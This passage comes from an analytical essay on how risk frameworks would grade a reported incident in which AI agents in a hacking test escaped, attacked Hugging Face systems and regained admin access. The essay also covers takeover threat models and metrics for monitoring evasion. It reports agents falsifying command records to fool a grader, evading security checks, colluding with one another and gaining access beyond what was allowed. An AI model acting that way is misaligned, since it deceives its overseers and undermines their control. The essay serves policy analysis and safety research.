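| **Apollo Research's three degrees** | Deviation | Limited damage, and OpenAI contained the agents once it understood what was happening | How to grade an event whose persistence exceeds its severity |
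| **China's five levels** | Probably major, the fourth level | A very capable system escaped from a test, but few people used it | How to combine the three dimensions, and what separates the top levels |
| **The European Code** | Loss of control, with no fixed tier | OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents | Whether the effect on the EU market was large enough, and where the developer sets its tiers |
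| **California's SB 53** | Below the catastrophic threshold, but possibly reportable | No known injuries or billion-dollar damage, but agents falsified records | Whether fooling an automated grader counts as subverting the developer's controls |
| **OpenAI's cybersecurity levels** | At least High, and arguably Critical | The agents found unknown flaws and broke into production systems without human direction | Whether the work of many agents counts as the ability of one model |
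| **OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers** | Between Tier 1 and Tier 2 | The agents deceived without prompting, but their written reasoning gave them away | What to do with a model that meets only part of a tier's description |

**Apollo Research.** The severity of what the agents did is well below the limit, but "relatively easy to contain" understates how hard they were to contain. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and all use of the research model by 25 July, but four days later it had to shut down another saved version from the same family.

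A Deviation also includes much smaller failures, such as Stix and colleagues' examples of a shopping agent that bought something without asking and a coding system that deleted a company's database. A category that covers both those failures and a coordinated attack by 700 agents is too broad to guide a response. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some contained events may be early warnings of worse ones, and this incident seems a good candidate.

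Under China's framework, the incident's level depends on how the grader weighs a very high score for intelligence against a low one for scale, as with other powerful models still in testing. A rating of "major" is a compromise between the two. TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework after the incident, and its list of risks includes models that break out of isolated tests. A low rating is therefore hard to defend, but the list doesn't determine which of the upper levels applies.

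**The European Union.** The incident counts as loss of control under the Code's plain wording, because humans had lost the ability to "reliably direct" the agents. Stix and colleagues argue for a narrower reading, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk and a systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market. They use this to exclude the shopping agent and the deleted database. The argument is weaker for Hugging Face, and a Commission official has said the escape did affect the EU market. The incident would probably not qualify under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was not impossible and, on the available evidence, not extremely costly.

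**California.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of behaviour that SB 53 associates with catastrophe, but the harm was too small to count as catastrophic. Only the law's rule on deception is likely to require a report. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the record of their commands. These were small experiments aimed at a grader the agents imagined. The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, including OpenAI's.

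SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI would have to report the incident only if it also concluded that the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The falsified records would then make the incident reportable, though the break-in alone would not.

**OpenAI.** The incident clearly meets the High level for cybersecurity, because the agents automated an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Whether it meets the Critical level is less clear, because one company's production systems may not count as the "many" critical systems that level requires, and the agents had a narrow goal rather than a broad one. But OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is hard to reconcile with its position that its first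 Critical model was Astra, in September.

The best defence of that position is that OpenAI rates individual models, and these agents pooled their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. But anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many. A rating based on a single agent would therefore understate the danger, so the tests for a Critical rating ought to include large groups of agents.

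Under the separate loss-of-control tiers, the agents' unprompted deception goes beyond Tier 1, which covers deception only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. But Tier 2 requires a model to evade monitoring of its written reasoning, and the agents were open in theirs, which counts against a Tier 2 grade.

### A takeover attempt or learned cheating?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued that the incident followed much of the same path as a takeover attempt would. Sceptics attribute it to poor containment and learned cheating, and think it is a mistake to read volition into the agents' behaviour.

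Considerable evidence supports the resemblance. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found each other, divided up the work and gathered access that could be useful for many purposes. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Some gave up their chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a very large remaining budget ended its run early after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

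The sceptics also have good evidence. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, told Fortune in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out, somewhat cautiously, what it could do. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on, and so did serious cases of agents sharing information through improvised channels.

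The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues described show that agents often recognised that what they were doing was outside their task. This contradicts an early sceptical suggestion, in Fortune's article a month earlier, that the agents might not have regarded it as cheating. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to join because it considered the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. Between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did. Poor containment alone can't explain this behaviour, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

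The evidence on whom the agents tried to deceive favours the sceptics. A system trying to escape human control would have reason to hide from humans, but these agents mostly tried to fool the automated grader and get past security checks that blocked their next step. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of hiding from people, such as bland descriptions attached to malicious files. However, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of this search, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

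The agents' reaction to losing access also suggests a limited aim. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of the remaining agents decided to wait or told the others that the route was closed, and they did not treat the revocation as an attack on themselves. But that same day, agents again took administrator control of the internal service that hosted their message board, and the key material they left behind let later agents back in. They may have wanted this access only to pass the test, but it would have been just as useful for a more harmful aim.

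The sceptics have more trouble explaining the agents' willingness to make sacrifices. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to risk failing so that other agents could pass. OpenAI says it had trained its models to collaborate, and that they carried this over to situations where they weren't supposed to collaborate. That is plausible, but a tendency to help other AI systems against the wishes of the people in charge is dangerous whatever its cause.

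OpenAI also tested the effect of the setting and found that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This supports the view that the test conditions were unusually bad. The reduction is less reassuring for large runs, because it took only one agent to start the main message board. If 2% of agents attacked infrastructure under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.02%, or ten agents in a run of 50,000.

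The sceptics are probably right about the agents' aim. The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing grade, and there is no good evidence that they sought lasting power over people. But Christiano is probably right about the course of events. In pursuing that grade, the agents did many of the things that a system seeking power would have to do, and OpenAI failed to notice most of them in time. Whether the same agents would have gone further matters more than whether to call this volition.

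Wijk and colleagues could not answer that, because the scope of their investigation excluded whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. They also had no access to the research model. A useful experiment would give similar agents the same opportunities in a sealed copy of the environment, but tell some of them that they had already passed. The cheating explanation would look much stronger if those agents stopped gathering access, and much weaker if they continued or began hiding from human reviewers when that helped them.

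## Arguments for and against a separate top tier for loss of control

There is a good case for reserving a top tier for irreversible losses of control, but a much weaker one for including every loss of control. Nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. Critics also argue that the damage would come through cyberattacks or weapons that frameworks already cover, and that the tier distracts governments from harms AI is causing now.

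### Irreversible harm at an unknown probability

Regulators can learn from most accidents, but if people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, nobody might be able to apply the lesson. Putting this risk in too high a tier wastes money, but regulators can correct that error the next year, whereas they may be unable to correct the error of putting it too low. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make it a national security priority.

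Dangers can't be ranked by severity alone. A collision with a large asteroid would be irreversible too, but no government puts asteroids above pandemics. If a permanent outcome were enough for the top tier, any scenario that ended in human extinction would qualify, however far-fetched.

Suppose a ministry compares three dangers over the next ten years (the figures are invented for illustration). It gives an AI-assisted pandemic a 1% chance of killing 20 million people, an expected toll of 200,000 deaths. It gives a cyberattack on hospitals a 20% chance of killing 5,000, an expected toll of 1,000. It thinks a severe loss of control would kill a billion people but has no idea how likely that is.

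| Assumed probability of loss of control | Expected deaths | Rank among the three |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 10 million | First, at 50 times the pandemic |
| **0.1%** | 1 million | First, at 5 times the pandemic |
| **0.01%** | 100,000 | Second, at half the pandemic |
| **0.001%** | 10,000 | Second, at a twentieth of the pandemic |
| **0.00001%** | 100 | Third, at a tenth of the cyberattack |

Loss of control ranks first only if its probability is above 0.02%. Two officials who estimate it at 0.1% and 0.01% would rank the risks differently, and neither could prove the other wrong.

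Irreversibility changes the result. If the ministry decides that a permanent loss is ten times as bad as the same number of deaths in a disaster from which civilisation recovers, the break-even probability falls from 0.02% to 0.002%. The ministry still has to estimate how likely the permanent loss is, unless it gives that loss infinite weight, which would put the asteroid at the top as well.

If half of the advisers put the probability of loss of control at 1% and the other half at 0.001%, the average is about 0.5%, and loss of control still ranks first by a wide margin. Averaging is the right way to combine the estimates of two equally credible groups, but almost the entire result comes from the more worried half.

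Counting deaths can also understate the harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive in a dystopia or become completely marginal. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe permanent disempowerment that could coexist with survival and even material prosperity, an outcome that would score zero in the ministry's table.

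Irreversible losses of control justify a top tier and action on weaker evidence than a regulator would want for a recoverable harm. An agent that operators can stop in an afternoon doesn't warrant the same treatment. Apollo Research's proposal to measure severity and persistence separately is useful here, since the top tier should require a high score on both. The argument from irreversibility doesn't require a precise probability, but it does require some evidence that the outcome is possible.

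### What the evidence supports

Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They found only early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems. However, they reported that models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight since January 2025, which makes the models' other abilities harder to test.

Two later reviews came to similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, found growing evidence of such abilities but judged them still insufficient for a full loss of control. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed the available tests and rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak. It attributes this rating to immature testing methods and warns against taking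 it to mean that the risk is low. That warning is fair, though immature methods don't show that the risk is high either.

#### The survey of 272 experts

The most systematic attempt to rank AI dangers is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

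The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated the severity only of those they claimed to know about. For AI misalignment, 125 experts gave ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world that makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

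The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, and misalignment.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Power centralisation** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
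| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |
| **AI misalignment** | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The study doesn't rank loss of control because it isn't one of the 24 risks. Misalignment is the closest, but three other categories also overlap with loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-proliferation, another category covers people handing over key decisions to AI, and the third covers failures among groups of interacting AI systems.

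In the study, misalignment has a lower average severity than false information but a higher chance of catastrophe. This is possible because a risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm (3) has the same average as one with equal chances of negligible harm (1) and catastrophe (5). A top tier is meant for catastrophic risks, so they should be ranked by their chance of catastrophe rather than their average severity. The scale also has no level above catastrophic, so human extinction and a $100 billion loss get the same rating. The study therefore can't show whether experts think loss of control deserves special treatment because it might be permanent.

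The percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Even with pragmatic efforts, the panel gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is hard to believe. But the last round ended before AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations in 2026, so the same experts might now rate misalignment higher.

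#### Estimates of the worst case

Other published estimates cover different events. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. Tournament estimates for catastrophes by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the death threshold was much higher, at 800 million in one tournament compared with one million in the Delphi study.

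Paul Christiano, who compared the Hugging Face incident to a takeover attempt, published his estimates in April 2023 in a post called *My views on "doom"*. He gave a 22% chance that humans would build AI systems that take over, and an 11% chance that most people would die as a result. So he thought about half of such takeovers would leave most people alive. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day without any new evidence.

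No record of similar events exists, so these figures summarize what informed people believe. Those beliefs have some value, but a regulator shouldn't treat the difference between 3% and 22% as a measurement.

Sceptics object more specifically that extinction requires a long chain of assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, describe six steps. An AI process must become hazardous, cause serious effects in the real world and spread widely. Attempts to stop it must then fail, the result must be a catastrophe for civilisation, and people must fail to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all six happening is 1.6%.

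This argument is a good answer to anyone who treats a sandbox escape as proof that extinction is likely. It is weak evidence that the risk is small, because the result depends so heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If each of the six steps is 80% likely, the result is 26%, and if each is 20% likely, it is 0.006%. The steps also aren't independent, since a system that can defeat the first attempt to stop it would probably be better than average at defeating the second. If the first step is 50% likely and each later one is 90% likely once the earlier steps have happened, the result is about 30%.

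There may also be many chains. Ten independent chains with a 1.6% chance each would give about a 15% chance that at least one occurs, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking one may leave others open. Permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, so it can skip several of the steps.

The evidence shows that some precursors to loss of control exist, but it does not support a reliable probability for the worst case. This is a reason to base a tier on conditions that testers can observe, such as a model reliably evading its monitors, rather than on estimates of that probability.

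### Is the harm counted twice?

Critics think loss of control shouldn't have its own tier because it is a cause of harms that frameworks already cover. To kill a million people, for example, an escaped AI system would need a means such as releasing a virus or shutting down hospitals through a cyberattack, and frameworks have tiers for both.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) provides some support for this objection. It compares six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, three of which appear here.

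| Dimension | Cyberattack | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intent:** does anyone mean to cause harm? | Yes | Either | No |
| **Competency:** does the AI do harm by succeeding or by failing? | Succeeding | Succeeding | Succeeding, or either |
| **Entity:** who acts? | People or AI | AI | People or AI |
| **Polarity:** how many agents does the harm involve? | One | One | Many |
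| **Linearity:** does the cause lead directly to the harm? | Yes | Yes | No, through feedback and interaction |
| **Reach:** who suffers? | Mainly those involved | Mainly those involved | Mainly those involved |
| **Order:** is the harm a direct effect? | Yes | Yes | Yes, or either |

Gradual loss of control has double answers because Chin's summary table differs from his detailed discussion. Some of the other entries are also debatable. His example of a sudden loss of control ends in human extinction, which is hard to describe as a harm mainly to those involved. He acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

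Sudden loss of control differs from a cyberattack only in intent and in who acts, and the two risks overlap even on those points. In Chin's example, a superintelligent system kills people with biological weapons and drones, so the deaths would also fit in a weapons category.

Double counting can distort a ranking. If a register gives AI cyber catastrophes a 2% chance and loss of control a 1% chance, but half of the loss-of-control cases are cyberattacks already included in the 2%, the total is 2.5% (2 + 1 − 0.5), not 3%. The Delphi study has this problem. Saeri and colleagues write that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", two of the study's highest-ranked risks. Adding the percentages for those two risks could therefore count the same cases twice.

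But tiers are used to choose safeguards as well as to add up harm, and the same harm can require different safeguards depending on its cause. A better lock can help prevent arson, for example, but not a house fire caused by faulty wiring.

Misuse of AI and loss of control often call for different safeguards. Against intentional misuse, Chin lists identity checks on customers and the disruption of malicious uses. But a model that acts on its own inside its developer's network has no customer account to check or suspend. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also doesn't help much if the model is the adversary. For risks from AI itself, Chin lists systems that don't act autonomously and better visibility into what agents do. These would do little to stop a terrorist who asks a well-behaved chatbot a series of innocent-looking questions.

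Some safeguards help against both misuse and loss of control. Strong security for a model's weights protects them from theft and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. A hospital that fixes flaws in its software is safer from any attacker, human or AI. This overlap saves money, but it is too small for a single tier to cover both risks.

The objection that a separate tier counts the same harm twice does not apply to gradual loss of control. In Chin's example, AI displaces human workers until people can't afford to live and lose their autonomy, without any cyberattack or weapon. A framework that dropped loss of control to avoid double counting would leave out this harm.

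It would therefore be sensible for frameworks to count deaths and damage once, by outcome, and to set safeguards by cause. Estimates of total expected harm should exclude loss of control wherever the same damage is already counted elsewhere, but loss of control needs a separate entry in rules for when a developer must contain a model.

### Whether to wait for superintelligence

One argument for proposals that reserve the top tier for superintelligence is that people can probably recover from a failure by a system less capable than they are, at least if they notice it in time. A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms, and developers who keep stopping for harmless models may take the alarms less seriously.

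The theory of a sudden takeover is also specifically about superintelligence. Chin traces it to two ideas: that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that greatly outperformed all humans would then tend to seek power whatever its developers intended, and people would have little chance of stopping it.

Even on this theory, superintelligence is a bad choice for the first warning threshold, because testers might confirm that a model has reached it too late to act. Chin himself wants developers to halt earlier, for instance when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

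The larger problem is with weaker systems. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them:

gap = capability of AI − capacity to control it

They admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. But the idea of a gap helps show that control can deteriorate while AI stays the same. For example, a hospital might let an AI system schedule staff, order medicines and assign beds. In the first year, its planners could take over within an hour. If, five years later, the planners have retired and nobody remembers how to do the job by hand, switching off the software would endanger patients, even if it is no more intelligent than before.

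Chin uses the stock market "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control because the move to automated trading had taken years, even though the crash itself took minutes. American share prices suddenly fell that day, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value, and rebounded within half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sale and the high-frequency trading programs that reacted to it. The crash shows that quite simple programs can get out of control when they interact. It is weaker evidence for permanent loss of control, since the market recovered so quickly.

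The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes this pattern with Hemingway's phrase about bankruptcy, "Gradually, and then suddenly." If that is right, a tier that begins at superintelligence would exclude the years when people could still change course easily.

Superintelligence is therefore better as a final limit than as a first trigger. Lower tiers should be triggered by what a model can already do to its overseers. Growing dependence on AI needs a different trigger, because it happens among a system's users and the developer may not see it. A health regulator could require hospitals to switch off their AI systems for a day and see whether staff can cope. A hospital that failed would have to retrain people or rely less on the system. These drills would test whether people still have effective authority to decide and whether they could replace the system, both of which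 Sienicki and Sienicki consider important.

### Present harms and large companies

Many people who work on discrimination or fraud think that talk of losing control draws attention away from problems that already have victims. PPC Land, a trade publication, complained in its report on the Delphi study that people had spent too long debating "science-fiction scenarios" while slower harms accumulated. One of the study's anonymous experts pointed to biased systems that influence court decisions, organ allocation and medical triage, and wrote that "these risks don't depend on speculative breakthroughs."

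Loss of control competes with existing harms for attention. A regulator with 50 technical staff can't assign all of them to both problems, and a minister who announces a plan to prevent human extinction may feel less pressure to fix a biased benefits system.

However, the Delphi panel worried about both present and future harms, so the study doesn't show that experts regard one group of dangers as fiction. Dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest chance of catastrophe in the table, include deceptive and self-proliferating AI. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to choose up to three top concerns from the full list, no risk came close to a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

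Critics also argue that strict tiers favour the largest companies. If the safeguards for a top tier cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% at one with $100 million. Warnings about superintelligence can also work as advertising, since a company that warns that its product could escape human control is telling customers how powerful the product is.

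Legislators can exempt small companies, as California does for most duties under SB 53. This lowers those companies' costs, but a company's revenue has little to do with whether its model can escape. A start-up with few customers could train a very capable model. It would be better to apply the same rules to every developer of a sufficiently capable model and to fund some of the testing with public money, so that a small company doesn't need a large safety department to comply.

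Even with public testing, a rule that only five companies could meet would give those companies more influence, though it would also reduce the number of developers that might lose control of a powerful system. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation at 11% even with pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues argue that this kind of problem needs competition policy and labour protections, and that technical safeguards on models can't fix it.

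Many safeguards would help with both present harms and loss of control. If a bank's AI agent must log which records it read and what it changed, the log can help an applicant challenge an unfair refusal and help an investigator find out whether the agent exceeded its permissions. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a reliable way to switch a system off also help with both. Other safeguards address only one of the two, such as audits for racial bias, which target present harms, and sealed test environments, which are meant to prevent an AI from escaping.

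The objection that a loss-of-control tier would divert resources from existing work is a good reason to fund the tier separately, but a weak reason not to create it. A government that creates the tier should provide new money and staff, because the critics would be right if it took them from the people who investigate biased decisions.

### What testers could measure in advance

A top tier needs warning signs that appear while people can still respond. The Institute for Security and Technology adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to detect approaching threats. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that would suggest a growing danger, from indications, which are documented cases of them. It proposes seven indicators:

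- **Scheming:** pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs, including by leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what the operator allowed.
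- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training.
- **Drift:** gradually losing alignment during use.

The institute reported in February 2026 that researchers or users had already seen all seven in some form. Its warning levels depend on where and how often the behaviour appears.

| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| **0** | No indicators |
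| **1** | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| **2** | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree on one indicator |
| **3** | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern |
| **4** | Widespread real incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| **5** | Control has fundamentally failed, and corrective measures don't work |

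This approach has the advantage of using events that outsiders can often check, but it handles some important cases badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. Yet they deceived, took unauthorised resources, coordinated with one another and broke into real systems, which resembles Level 4. The short definitions also leave unclear whether an event must meet every condition for Level 4 or only one.

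A risk level based on incident counts may also rise because companies have started reporting honestly, or fall because a system has become better at hiding. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty when an enemy is quiet, but they usually have other sources of information. AI regulators would also need sources beyond incident reports.

Direct tests of models could supply them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, start from criminology, where some theories explain crime as a combination of motive, ability and weak supervision. They give a model separate scores for misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, based on 29 tasks that cover 13 kinds of behaviour. They then multiply the three:

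loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

For example, a hypothetical model with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 would get an overall score of 0.09, because the three are multiplied. If it became perfect at evading monitors, its overall score would double to 0.18. If it had no misaligned motive, its overall score would be zero, however capable it was. The capability score includes cyberattacks and weapons, so they count as contributors to loss of control rather than as separate harms.

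Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failures by building 20 simulated scenarios with 20 test cases each. The scenarios covered hidden goals, unauthorised self-improvement, attacks on rival agents and cooperation between AI systems to get around restrictions. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring model did not detect this. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For individual scenarios it fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

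GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. A framework based only on capability would have put both models in the same tier.

The evidence for the score is thin. With only 13 models, a standard calculation puts the true correlation between about 0.54 and 0.95. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The test was also partly circular, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario from the behaviours that the score measures. The monitor was GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than the monitors that leading companies could use by the end of 2026. The study shows that simple tests can predict results in harder simulations, which is useful, but nobody has shown that they predict a real loss of control.

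Multiplying the scores also lets an error in the motive score distort the total. If the model in the invented example recognised the tests and behaved well, its measured motive might fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and its total from 0.09 to 0.009, even though it would act the same as before outside the tests. A regulator could avoid this by setting the tier from the product of capability and evasion, which would stay at 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), and using the motive score only to raise the tier.
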